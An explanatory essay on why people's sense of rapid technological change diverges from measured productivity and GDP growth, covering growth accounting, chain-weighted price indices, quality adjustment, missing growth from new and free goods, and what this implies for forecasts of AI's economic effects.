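# Why felt technological change and measured productivity diverge, and what that means for AI forecasts

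## What productivity statistics measure and what people notice

Productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given amount of work and equipment. Over long periods, its growth determines how fast material living standards can rise, and new technology is one of the main sources of that growth. Yet American productivity growth has not reliably been fastest in the years when people saw the most new technology arrive in their homes and workplaces. Economists have written of a "productivity paradox" since the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in the paradox, because many workers report that it saves them time, but its effect on national output remains uncertain.

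### Growth in output per hour since 1891

Robert Gordon's *Is US economic growth over?* (2012) splits the years from 1891 to 2012 into four periods and calculates how fast American output per hour grew in each. Chad Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a paper written for the think tank Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, gives figures up to 2026.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Source | What was changing in daily life |
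|---|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.33% | Gordon | Electric light, running water, indoor toilets, cars, radio, refrigerators, television, jet travel |
| 1972–1996 | 1.38% | Gordon | Cash machines, barcode scanners, personal computers with word processors and spreadsheets |
| 1996–2004 | 2.46% | Gordon | The web and online shopping |
| 2004–2012 | 1.33% | Gordon | Smartphones, tablets, Facebook and Twitter |
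| 2010s | about 1.5% | Syverson | Smartphones for most adults, streaming, taxi and delivery apps |
| Mid-2022 to 2026 | about 2.2% | Syverson | The return from the pandemic, chatbots and other AI tools |

Differences of a percentage point in annual growth add up because they compound. Output per hour doubles in about 30 years at 2.33% a year, but takes about 50 at 1.38%. The slowdown after 1972 was therefore large, and it came just as computers were moving into offices, banks and shops. Growth revived for eight years as the web spread, then fell back as smartphones and social media changed how people spent their days. The long period of fast growth at the top of the table includes the 1950s and 1960s, some seventy years or more after inventors produced the first electric light and workable petrol engine. Gordon thinks the inventions of the late nineteenth century mattered more than anything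 since.

The two halves of the table are not directly comparable. Gordon divides output by hours worked in the whole economy, including government. Syverson uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures and puts growth in 1995–2004 at nearly 3.0% a year, while Gordon has 2.46% for almost the same years. Coverage probably accounts for much of the difference, since the Bureau's headline series covers only nonfarm businesses, leaving out government, where statisticians record little productivity growth. The 3.0% is therefore the right comparison for the 2.2% since mid-2022. Recent growth is clearly faster than in the 2010s but still well below that of the web boom. Syverson calculates that ten years of growth at the recent rate would leave GDP per head 7% higher than ten years at the previous rate.

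The table leaves out the pandemic, when productivity jumped and then dropped. Syverson considers those swings mostly spurious, partly because the mix of work changed. When restaurants close and software firms stay open, average output per hour rises even if no business has become more productive.

### From GDP to total factor productivity

Real GDP is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for price changes. Final goods exclude inputs such as a baker's flour, because the price of the bread already includes them. If spending on final goods and services rises by 5% while their prices rise by 3%, real GDP grows by about 2%.

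Labour productivity, the measure in the table, is real output per hour worked. It can rise for reasons that have little to do with new knowledge. For example, a firm that buys each worker a second machine of the same kind will usually get more output per hour. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), which is real output per unit of combined inputs, chiefly labour and capital (the equipment, buildings and software that people use to produce other things).

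To separate these sources of growth, economists use a method called growth accounting, which rests on one equation:

output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × hours growth) + TFP growth

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to capital owners and workers, and they add up to one. They serve as weights because an input in a competitive market earns roughly what it adds to output. If capital earns 40% of income, 1% more capital should add about 0.4% to output.

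Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and that capital's share is 0.4 and labour's 0.6. Capital then contributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points and labour 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Together they account for 2.2 of the 3 points, and the remaining 0.8 is TFP growth. Labour productivity grows by 3 − 1 = 2%, of which 0.8 points come from TFP and 1.2 from the increase in capital per hour worked (0.4 × the 3-point gap between capital growth and hours growth).

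Statisticians calculate TFP as what remains after the subtraction, so any error in the other terms ends up in it. If output in the example had really grown by 3.5% and statisticians had missed half a percentage point of that growth, they would report TFP growth of 0.8% instead of the true 1.3%. Much of the argument about the productivity paradox is about such errors. The choice between labour productivity and TFP matters less for the broad pattern of recent decades, because the ups and downs that Syverson describes in labour productivity also appear in TFP.

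### What people notice

Felt change is how much people perceive technology to be altering their daily life and work. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they have to ask people. They can run opinion surveys, ask workers how much time a tool saves them, or offer people a hypothetical choice between technologies.

Self-reported time savings come closest to productivity. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, 62% of workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past 12 months. The figure was 70% among people on higher incomes and 54% in low-income households. But an hour saved raises measured productivity only if the worker uses it to produce more or the employer pays for fewer hours. If a worker finishes a report early and spends the rest of the afternoon reading the news, the worker benefits but recorded output per hour does not change.

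Hypothetical choices can reveal how much people value a technology they have stopped noticing. Gordon asked lecture audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets. They laughed because they would so obviously keep the plumbing. He had not tried the question on 15-year-olds, who he suspected could not imagine life without either Facebook or bathrooms. People can value running water more than all their new gadgets and still feel that the gadgets are changing life quickly, because the choice is about the value of what they already have, not the pace of change.

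More fundamentally, felt change and productivity can diverge because people notice what is new and what they themselves consume, while statisticians divide market output by paid hours. YouGov, a polling company, found that Americans were especially likely to have noticed major technological shifts in communication, media and entertainment. But a large change in daily life can fall outside both market output and paid hours. According to a survey that Gordon cites, the average North Carolina housewife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tonnes of water. Piped water ended that labour, but productivity statistics had never counted her hours or the water she carried.

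Productivity can also rise through changes that few people notice. Telephone companies were producing bills from stacks of punch cards by 1960, and banks and insurers soon printed their statements by computer. These changes cut the clerical work behind each bill, which raises output per hour, but customers had little reason to feel that their lives had changed.

### Surveys of felt change over the decades

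There is little evidence on how people's sense of technological change has varied over time. There seems to be no long-running survey that asks people how fast technology is changing their own lives. The nearest substitute is an American survey question asking whether people agree that "science makes our way of life change too fast". This question mixes speed with disapproval, since someone who finds change rapid but welcome should disagree.

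Versions of the complaint that science makes life change too fast date back to at least the late 1950s. A researcher told psychologists then that most Americans felt this way, according to *Americans View Science Favorably*, a report of his talk in the student newspaper The Michigan Daily. Regular figures begin later. The National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018) gives 53% agreement in 1979, 37% in 1990, 33% in 2004 and 51% in 2016. A later federal compilation, NCSES's *Science and Technology*, adds 47% for 2022.

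If these answers track productivity growth at all, they move in the opposite direction. Agreement averaged 43% in the seven surveys from 1979 to 1995, when productivity was growing slowly. It averaged 37% in the four from 1997 to 2004, when growth was fast, and 46% in the four from 2006 to 2012, after growth had slowed again. This pattern is weak evidence, because three different organisations ran the surveys, and the jump from 33% in 2004 to 44% in 2006 coincides with a switch from one to another. Agreement also dropped from 51% to 42% and returned to 51% between 2010 and 2014, a swing too large to be sampling error and too quick to reflect changes in daily life. The most reliable finding is the fall in agreement between 1979 and 1990, which happened within a single series of surveys. Fewer Americans complained about the pace of change over those years, while the personal computer arrived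 and measured productivity grew slowly.

Recent survey answers depend heavily on what the question is about. NORC's *Americans’ Evolving Views on Science* (2025) reports that only 29% agreed with the old statement about science in September 2025, down from 41% in 1998. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, takes the drop as a sign of growing comfort with scientific advance. Survey method may explain as much of it, since 94% of the 2025 respondents answered on the web, and people agree more readily with a statement when an interviewer reads it to them. A year later, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. NORC drew both samples from the same panel of households. In Ipsos' *Reacting to Change*, 75% of Americans said in 2024 that the world in general was changing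 too fast.

Comparisons between countries suggest that such answers reflect unease more than exposure to new technology, which makes it harder still to use them as a measure of how fast technology is changing. In 2001, 38% of Americans and 61% of Europeans agreed with the statement about science, according to the National Science Board, although both had much the same technology. The more Americans knew about science, the less likely they were to agree. In 2024, 63% of people across the European Union agreed, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The share was 90% in Greece and lowest in Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands, which are among the EU's heaviest users of digital services.

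Open-ended questions avoid the complaint built into that wording. In 1972, interviewers asked 980 Californians what had changed most in the life of the average citizen since 1945. Almost half named at least one technological change, though the interviewers had mentioned science and technology among their examples (La Porte and Metlay, *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies*, 1974). When pollsters asked Americans in 2017 for the biggest improvement to life in the past 50 years, 42% named technology and 14% named medicine and health, the next most common answer (Pew Research Center, *Four-in-ten Americans credit technology with improving life most*, 2017). The two questions differ too much to show a trend, but many people named technology in both surveys.

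Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services using AI have profoundly changed their daily life in the past three to five years. The share agreeing was 49% in 2022 and 53% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Ipsos reports 54% for 2026. Use of AI has grown enormously since the 2022 survey, which preceded the release of ChatGPT, but the answers have hardly changed. The set of countries varied from year to year, which makes the comparison less reliable, but a more likely explanation is that "profoundly changed" has no fixed scale and people adjust their standard as they get used to the technology.

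Surveys therefore cannot show whether life is changing faster than it used to. ITIF (2019), a think tank that promotes innovation, argues that it is not, and that change is probably slower than in some earlier periods, even though many people feel it is accelerating.

### Technologies large enough to move the totals

Most inventions are too narrow to show up in national figures, whatever people feel about them. If a new machine raises productivity by half in an industry that makes 2% of GDP, total output gets a one-time increase of about 1%. Spread over ten years, that adds about a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth, which is smaller than the usual revisions to the data.

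The exceptions are general purpose technologies, which have many uses across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer are the standard examples, and Syverson considers AI a plausible addition. He estimates that past booms accompanying such technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Those booms often came long after the technology did, and economists have offered several explanations for the gap between what people saw and what statisticians recorded.

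Statisticians weight each good by what people spend on it, so a good that becomes almost free adds little to measured growth. They may also miss quality improvements, new products, and free services. Recent inventions may matter less than electricity and plumbing did. Firms may need decades to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did with the electric motor and offices with the computer. Their spending on training and redesign may make measured productivity growth too low at first and too high later. People may also misjudge how much a new tool helps them.

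## Why goods that become very cheap add little to measured growth

To calculate real growth, statisticians work out how much the quantity of each good and service has grown, then take an average in which each item counts in proportion to its share of spending:

real growth = sum, over all goods, of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If people spend 20% of their money on a good, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. A good with a tiny share of spending can therefore grow very quickly and barely affect the total. Quality-adjusted American computer output grew by 60% a year between 1996 and 1998. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculates that this added only 0.6 percentage points a year to GDP growth, which implies that computers made up about 1% of spending.

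When a good becomes much cheaper, its share of spending falls unless people buy enough more of it to make up for the lower price.

### Apples and brass

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth illustrates the effect with an economy that makes only apples and brass. A new technique cuts the price of brass by 90%, so people buy five times as much.

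| | Apple price | Apples | Brass price | Brass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1.00 | 3 units | $1.00 | 3 units |
| Year 1 | $1.00 | 3 units | $0.10 | 15 units |

At year-0 prices, output rises from 3 × $1 + 3 × $1 = $6 to 3 × $1 + 15 × $1 = $18, or 3.0-fold. At year-1 prices, it rises from 3 × $1 + 3 × $0.10 = $3.30 to 3 × $1 + 15 × $0.10 = $4.50, or 1.36-fold. The quantities are the same in both calculations, but brass makes up half of year-0 output at the old prices and 9% at the new ones, so the fivefold increase in brass adds 200% to output at the old prices and 36% at the new ones.

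Neither year's prices are more correct than the other's, so economists usually multiply the two results and take the square root, which here gives √(3.0 × 1.36) ≈ 2.02. This is called the Fisher index. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, calculates a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together into a long series, a method called chain weighting.

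Wentworth was puzzled that American real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though his laptop or smartphone would have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income then, if anyone could have built it. He attributes the low figure to statisticians valuing past output at recent prices. By his rough guess, the price of a transistor has fallen at least a trillionfold, so at recent prices all the transistors of 1960 were worth almost nothing, and the growth in their number over the following decades was also worth almost nothing. He concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least.

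Real GDP has grown remarkably smoothly through several technological upheavals, and some forecasters therefore expect AI progress to be smooth as well. Wentworth used to find this argument fairly strong. He now thinks the smoothness of GDP is almost no evidence about AI, because even after a huge jump in AI, statisticians would value output at the prices after the jump. Whatever AI had not made cheap would then dominate the total, and the GDP curve would still look smooth.

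### What chain weighting changes

Chain weighting makes more difference over long periods than Wentworth thinks, and he mentions it only in a disclaimer. Until 1996, BEA calculated growth using one fixed year's prices, and the results depended heavily on which year it chose. Whelan recalculated American growth in 1998 this way and got 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices, because the computers of 1998 appear more valuable at older prices. Each time BEA moved its base year forward, it also changed the growth rates of earlier decades. In *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, Landefeld and Parker (1997) describe this as rewriting economic history.

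With chaining, each year's growth is calculated using prices from only that year and the year before. An International Monetary Fund manual recommends chained Fisher indices for GDP and accepts a simpler chained formula. Most rich countries now chain their figures. The sixfold rise that puzzled Wentworth is a chained figure, so his account of transistors losing their value in hindsight does not describe how BEA calculated it.

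Extending his example shows what chaining preserves. Suppose that in each round the price of brass falls by 90% and people buy five times as much of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same.

| Round | Brass's share of spending beforehand | Growth in chained real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 102% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 20% | 41% |
| 4 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 6% | 13% |

After five rounds, brass output has risen 3,125-fold and chained real GDP about 6.6-fold. GDP would have grown more than 1,500-fold if measured at the first year's prices, but only 3% at the last year's prices. Chained GDP therefore retains the gains from the rounds when people spent a lot on brass, even after the price falls further. But each new round adds less, and the fifth fivefold increase adds about an eighth as much as the first.

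Cheaper brass adds less and less to measured growth only because brass takes up a shrinking share of spending. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) describes an economy where productivity grows by 10% a year in computers and not at all in oranges. If people always spend half their money on each, chained growth stays at 5% a year indefinitely, however cheap computers become.

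Chaining also reverses a comparison made in the comments on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*. One commenter calculated that if apples and brass both became twice as easy to produce, and total spending fell to $4.50 as in the original example, output would grow 1.5-fold. Because 1.5 is more than 1.36, the commenter suggested that modest progress everywhere raises measured growth more than extreme progress in a few industries. Measured with the Fisher index, however, growth in the brass economy is 2.02-fold. Narrow progress raises measured growth less than broad progress only after the improving good has lost much of its share, which happens by the third round in the table.

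Real technologies seem to follow a similar course. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a pattern that the economist Philip Trammell had explained in an interview. Most measured growth comes from goods that are neither new nor mature, because new goods grow fast but have almost no share of GDP, while mature goods may have a large share but hardly grow. The essay roughly estimates that smartphones peaked at 1 to 1.5% of GDP and have since stopped growing, and that cloud computing is now about 0.6% of GDP and growing by 20% a year, which adds roughly 0.12 percentage points to annual growth.

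Wentworth's inference about AI only partly holds. If AI suddenly doubled the output of something that takes a tenth of people's spending, and that share did not fall, chained GDP would jump by about 10%. Wentworth accepts that a boom in one industry can produce good growth in chained GDP for a few years. A smooth GDP curve is therefore some evidence that no such jump has happened, but it is much weaker evidence about technologies that are cheap from the start.

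A commenter called maximkazhenkov gave the example of a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill is expensive at first and its price falls gradually, people will spend heavily on it as production expands, and GDP will rise a lot. If a company sells the same pill for almost nothing from the start, it adds little to GDP directly. Healthcare spending could collapse, and GDP might even fall.

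### Whether cheap goods deserve a low weight

Several commenters thought cheap goods should count for little. Economists use prices as weights because people keep buying a good until one more unit is worth no more to them than it costs. When the price falls, they start buying it for less valuable uses too. maximkazhenkov pointed out that a transistor in 1960 might have helped run a bank or plan a space mission, while many transistors today help people watch short videos. Another commenter observed that someone would gladly swap an iPhone for a house but could never get a hundred houses for it.

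Ege Erdil generalized the argument with the example of wine from the year 2058. Nobody can produce it today at any price, but in 2058 it will suddenly be affordable. Measured by production cost, this is as complete a revolution as the transistor, yet it will hardly change anyone's life. Erdil concluded that growth figures ought to reflect what people gain from a good, regardless of how far its cost has fallen, and that prices do this well for small changes over short periods. Prices cannot measure how much better life is than in 1960, because they reflect only what people would give up for a little more of each good.

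Wentworth replied that the first few iPhones were worth far more to their owners than the billionth, so current prices understate the total gain. He also added a note to his essay conceding that 1960 prices would measure value no better. His point about the first iPhones is a stronger objection to using fixed recent prices than to chaining. A chained index values early sales growth at early prices and later growth at later prices, so it captures much of the extra value of the first units. It still omits what buyers would have paid above the first price, one of several gains from new and free goods that the data miss.

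They still disagreed about whether anyone could detect an electronics revolution from the GDP curve alone. Wentworth thought the curve would look almost the same without one, at least where prices fall by more than purchases rise. Erdil replied that this is false if people keep spending a constant share of their income on electronics. Whelan's figures suggest an answer in between. Computers accounted for about a sixth of American growth in 1996–98 (0.6 of 3.8 points), which is easy to see in the breakdown by product but small enough to miss in the total.

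Wentworth still prefers old prices for showing how strange the future might look to people today, since he thinks that GDP at 1960 prices shows how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. But a single product that has become extremely cheap can dominate such a figure. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. GDP would explode if the juice were valued at today's price, but people would simply be living in an odd world with free orange juice.

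### How new goods can slow growth while people become better off

Trammell, who works at the research group Epoch AI, has a more basic criticism of real GDP, which would apply even if statisticians recorded every price and quantity perfectly. The share-weighted average reliably measures prosperity only if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. Someone with ten times the budget would buy ten times as much bread and ten times as many concert tickets.

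In such a world the formula is exact. Relative prices match the relative value people put on one more unit of each good. Multiplying each good's share of spending by its growth and adding the results therefore gives the percentage increase in how well off people are, on a scale where twice as much of everything counts as twice as well off. The order in which the goods improve doesn't affect the result. But real people divide their spending differently as they get richer. As Trammell notes, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does.

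To show what can go wrong, he uses the example of an economy that at first produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and once performances are established, their supply grows by only 1% a year. The enjoyment people can get from eating in a day has a limit, as does the enjoyment they can get from listening to music, and their well-being is the sum of the two.

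As food becomes abundant, an extra meal is worth less, and people spend a larger share of their money on quartet music. With growth of 5% in food and 1% in quartets, overall growth is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3% when quartets take half of all spending. It is 1.4% when they take 90%, and in the long run it falls towards 1%. Everyone is better off than if quartets had never existed, since they have just as much food and the music as well. Yet real GDP is eventually lower than it would have been without the invention. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) treats this as a form of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of spending to move towards industries where productivity grows slowly.

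If the quartets then disappear, people have exactly the food they would have had anyway. But real GDP falls below the level it would have reached without the quartets, because the economy has lost a good on which people were spending heavily. Two economies that produce identical goods today can therefore have different real GDP because their histories differ, which economists call path dependence.

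Trammell says that specialists in price indices have long understood the problem but too many other economists have forgotten it. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies of China and the United States* (2017) describes three countries with identical starting and finishing conditions, for which standard methods give growth rates from 2% to 3.5%. Path dependence can also produce measured growth when output ends where it started. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a good that goes in and out of fashion while everything else stays the same. If the good's output doubles when it takes 10% of spending, measured GDP rises by 10%. If its output then halves when it takes 1%, measured GDP falls by only 0.5%. The economy is producing what it did at the start, but chained real GDP is about 9.5% higher. The example requires an unusually large swing in the good's share of spending,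 and the essay does not present it as realistic.

### Steady growth while every good becomes free

In the quartet example, growth slows because the new good improves slowly. Trammell also has a model in which every good improves explosively, yet GDP growth stays constant.

The model has an endless range of goods, numbered continuously, and good n becomes free at time n. Before then, a unit costs n − t, where t is the current time, so a good that will become free in half a period costs 0.5. Consuming a quantity x of any good gives 1 − e^(−x) units of well-being, which approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it. People have a fixed budget of ¼ per period.

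People consume unlimited amounts of everything that is already free. They spend their whole budget on goods that will become free within the next period, because later ones are still too expensive. Writing i for the time left until a good becomes free:

- the quantity people buy is −ln(i)
- the good's share of spending is −4i × ln(i)
- the growth rate of its quantity is −1 / (i × ln(i))

Multiplying the share by the growth rate gives 4 for every good. A good that is a hundredth of a period from becoming free grows about 7.5 times as fast as one that is half a period away, but its share is smaller by the same factor. Adding up the contributions of all goods between i = 0 and i = 1 gives GDP growth of 400% in every period.

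Trammell uses books to illustrate how this might work. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so its supply has become effectively infinite. People spend their money on new books, which are scarce, rather than on extra copies.

Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps explain why growth in the most advanced economies has been so steady since population growth stopped being its main source. If so, Wentworth was right that a smooth curve can hide revolutions in individual goods, and chain weighting does not solve the problem. But Trammell chose the equations to make the cancellation exact. Growth could speed up or slow down under other assumptions about tastes or technology, and we cannot tell from the model which assumptions fit the real economy.

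The same accounting can also make growth look larger than people would expect. In another example from the LessWrong essay, one new good arrives every ten years. It accounts for 10% of spending while its output grows by 50% a year, then its output stops growing. Nothing else improves. GDP grows by 5% a year, so after a century it is 132 times as large. The shops now offer perhaps 110 kinds of optional goods, up from 100, and necessities are no easier to afford.

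### Comparing countries and comparing futures

GDP is still useful for comparing countries. Trammell agrees that at any given time, people in countries with higher GDP are almost always better off, and that within a country, GDP and prosperity rise together over both short and long periods. His claim is about possible futures. He thinks that if people today could learn which of two paths technology had taken by 2046, they should often hope it was the one with slower GDP growth.

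To show how both statements can be true, he imagines a list of possible inventions, each improving more slowly than the one before. Food grows by 5% a year, string quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and so on. If people invent the first n goods, long-run growth is 5/n%. A world with more inventions is better to live in but grows more slowly. Within any one world, though, richer countries can afford more of everything, a bad harvest lowers both GDP and well-being, and later centuries are more prosperous than earlier ones. Historical data from such a world would show GDP and prosperity moving together, and a forecaster who used that link to choose between futures would wrongly prefer the one with faster growth and fewer inventions.

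The argument depends on new goods improving more slowly than old ones. Trammell admits that this is often untrue, since semiconductors have improved far faster than musical performances. He says it might still happen because researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, and because companies may learn more slowly how to make things they still produce in small numbers. Both reasons are plausible, but he does not estimate the size of either effect. His examples show that faster growth can accompany a worse future, but they do not show that it often would.

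He takes the argument mainly as a reason to be more uncertain about AI's effect on growth. If robots could make everything, including more robots, output could grow as fast as they multiply. Octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so he considers growth millions of times faster than today's a natural central case for a fully automated economy. But people might shift their spending to new goods that improve slowly, and GDP growth could then fall below its current rate. He also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, will permanently hold growth below ten times its current rate. His median forecast is that growth peaks at about ten times today's rate.

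Trammell tentatively allows that GDP growth might be a reasonable proxy for how fast the world feels like it is changing, if a good's share of spending roughly matches its share of people's attention. Smartphones don't fit that condition, because they never accounted for much more than 1% of GDP, but many owners look at theirs for hours a day. Rent takes up a far larger share of most budgets, but few tenants think about it until it goes up.

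## What the statistics leave out: better quality, new goods and free services

Even with the right formula, statisticians get the wrong growth rate if they use the wrong prices. They rarely observe quantities directly, so they calculate real growth by subtracting estimated inflation from the growth in spending. Overstating inflation by one percentage point therefore lowers measured growth in both real GDP and productivity by one point.

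### Adjusting prices for quality

The Bureau of Labor Statistics follows the prices of the same products in the same shops from month to month to calculate the consumer price index. When a shop replaces a product with a new model, part of any price difference may reflect better quality. *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), written by the Boskin Commission's panel of economists for the US Senate Finance Committee, describes five ways the Bureau handled such replacements.

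| Method | What statisticians do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | Treat the whole price difference as inflation | A better model at the same price counts as no improvement |
| Deletion | Drop the product and assume its price moved like those of similar products | The remaining products may be older ones whose prices have stopped falling |
| Linking | Treat the price gap between two models on sale together as the value of the extra quality | If buyers flock to the new model, it is worth more to them than the gap |
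| Cost estimation | Subtract what the improvement cost to make | Some improvements cost little, such as car steel that no longer rusts |
| Hedonic regression | Estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, then subtract the value of added features | Some improvements don't appear in the list of features |

Hedonic regression is the most ambitious method, but it has failed even for computers. Official price figures implied that personal computers of a given price did not improve at all in the five years after 2010, according to *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016). One reason is that the Bureau adjusted mainly for technical features such as processor speed. Between 2000 and 2013, a microprocessor price index adjusted for benchmark performance fell over 20 percentage points a year faster than one adjusted for technical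 features.

Services are even harder to measure. Statisticians can price a day in hospital, but patients are paying to get better. In research that the Boskin Commission cites, the price of heart attack treatment, measured the usual way, rose by 3.3% a year between 1983 and 1994, but the cost of achieving a given gain in life expectancy fell by 1.1% a year.

### Goods that arrive late or replace others

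A product's price often falls fastest in its first years on sale, so a price index that adds the product late can miss much of the decline. Room air conditioners were common in American shops by 1951 but were not added to the consumer price index until 1964. Video recorders and personal computers were added in 1987. At the end of 1996, more than 40 million Americans had mobile phone subscriptions, but the index still excluded mobile phones. Byrne and colleagues note that the prices of such products had typically fallen by about 80% by the time the index included them.

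Even then, the Bureau did not compare a new product with the old one that did the same job. It did not count the saving as a fall in prices when families began renting films instead of going to the cinema, or when they bought an encyclopedia on a disc instead of thirty bound volumes.

A less obvious error arises when one company's product drives another's off the market. Statisticians then usually assume that the vanished product's price changed at the same rate as the prices of surviving ones. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 80% of products don't improve and rise in price by 4%. Another 10% are improved by their existing producers, and the last 10% are replaced by better products from new producers. In both of these groups, quality-adjusted prices fall by 6%. True inflation is therefore 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2%, but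 statisticians leave the last group out of the average and calculate 2.9%. If total spending grows by 4%, they report real growth of 1.1% when it was really 2%.

### The price of light

The history of lighting shows how large such errors can become when one technology repeatedly replaces another. The economist William Nordhaus chose to study lighting because people have always wanted the same thing from a lamp, although the ways of producing light have changed completely. He burned 9 kilograms of wood and measured the firelight with a light meter, then measured the light from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. Measurements like these let him calculate the price of light itself, rather than the price of a candle or a unit of electricity.

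HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists Nordhaus's figures for lumens (a unit of visible light) per watt: 0.002 for a wood fire, 0.06 for a sesame-oil lamp, 2.6 for an electric bulb of 1883, and 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992. Nordhaus says in NPR's *The history of light* (2019) that a day's work bought ten minutes of light in ancient Babylon and about five hours once people had kerosene.

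Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, compared this true price with a conventional price index for lighting and found that the index overstates the rise in price since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or 3.6 to 3.9% a year. In *Seven centuries of energy services*, Fouquet and Pearson estimate that lighting in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, and that the average person used 6,500 times as much.

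But lighting is a small part of spending. An estimate in Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) puts it at a steady 0.72% of world GDP over the past 300 years. At that share, even an error as large as the one Nordhaus found lowers measured GDP growth by less than 0.03 percentage points a year, or about 5% of GDP over two centuries. Statisticians can evidently miss almost all the improvement in a good, but how much growth they miss in total depends on how many other goods resemble light.

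### Estimates of the missing growth

The Boskin Commission tried to answer this by going through 27 categories of consumer spending, using research where it existed and judgement elsewhere. For example, it guessed that shoppers would pay 10% extra for the variety and convenience of a 1996 supermarket compared with one from thirty years earlier, or about 0.3% a year. Weighted by spending, the errors from new goods and quality changes came to 0.6 percentage points a year. The index also missed some of the savings shoppers made by switching to cheaper products and shops. The Commission concluded that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 points a year in total, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

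The error in GDP growth was smaller, because GDP includes more than consumer spending and chain weighting already captures some of the switching. The Bureau later changed many of its methods. After those changes, Brent Moulton, a former official at the agency that compiles GDP, estimated the error in the consumer price index at 0.85 points, the Sun Journal reports.

Aghion and colleagues avoid such product-by-product judgements. They reason that if new producers offer much better products than statisticians assume, surviving producers must be losing customers to them. The more market share the survivors lose, the more growth statisticians have missed:

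missing growth ≈ percentage fall in survivors' market share ÷ (σ − 1)

Here σ (sigma) measures how readily buyers switch between producers. If survivors' share falls by 1% in a year and σ is 3, statisticians have missed about 0.5% of growth. When buyers switch more readily, the same loss of share implies a smaller improvement.

Aghion and colleagues use employment at American workplaces to measure market share, and estimate that statisticians missed 0.54 percentage points of growth a year between 1983 and 2013. The same method gives about 0.5 points for France between 2004 and 2015, according to the Institut Louis Bachelier. Shops, hotels and restaurants account for over 60% of the missing American growth, perhaps because national chains were opening new branches. Manufacturing accounts for only 2%. The estimate assumes that a workplace stops introducing new products after five years. If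 the researchers count new workplaces from the day they open instead of waiting five years for them to grow, the missing growth falls to 0.23 points.

### Free services and work done at home

None of these estimates covers services that people don't pay for. When advertisers fund a video site, statisticians treat the site's output as an input to the advertisers' products, so GDP doesn't include viewing as household consumption. Some researchers have added such services to household consumption, valued at the advertising that pays for them. This barely changes measured growth, because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of GDP.

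GDP also leaves out work that people do for themselves. A restaurant meal adds its full price to GDP, while a home-cooked one adds only the cost of the ingredients. Byrne and colleagues argue that using Facebook or Google is like home cooking, because people combine an internet connection they have bought with their own time. They compare it to a parent who buys a football and spends an afternoon playing with the children, which adds only the purchase of the ball to GDP.

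*Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) proposes valuing free services by asking large numbers of people how much money they would accept to go without one. The answer measures consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. In some of the experiments, participants risk losing the service, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. The paper uses the results to calculate GDP-B, an expanded measure in which the B stands for benefits. This measure treats the arrival of a new good as a fall in price, from the level at which nobody would have bought it to what people actually pay.

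The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* applies the method to AI. It asks whether people would give up all tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in exchange for $10, $100 or $200. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, report the results for American adults:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
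| Median value | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

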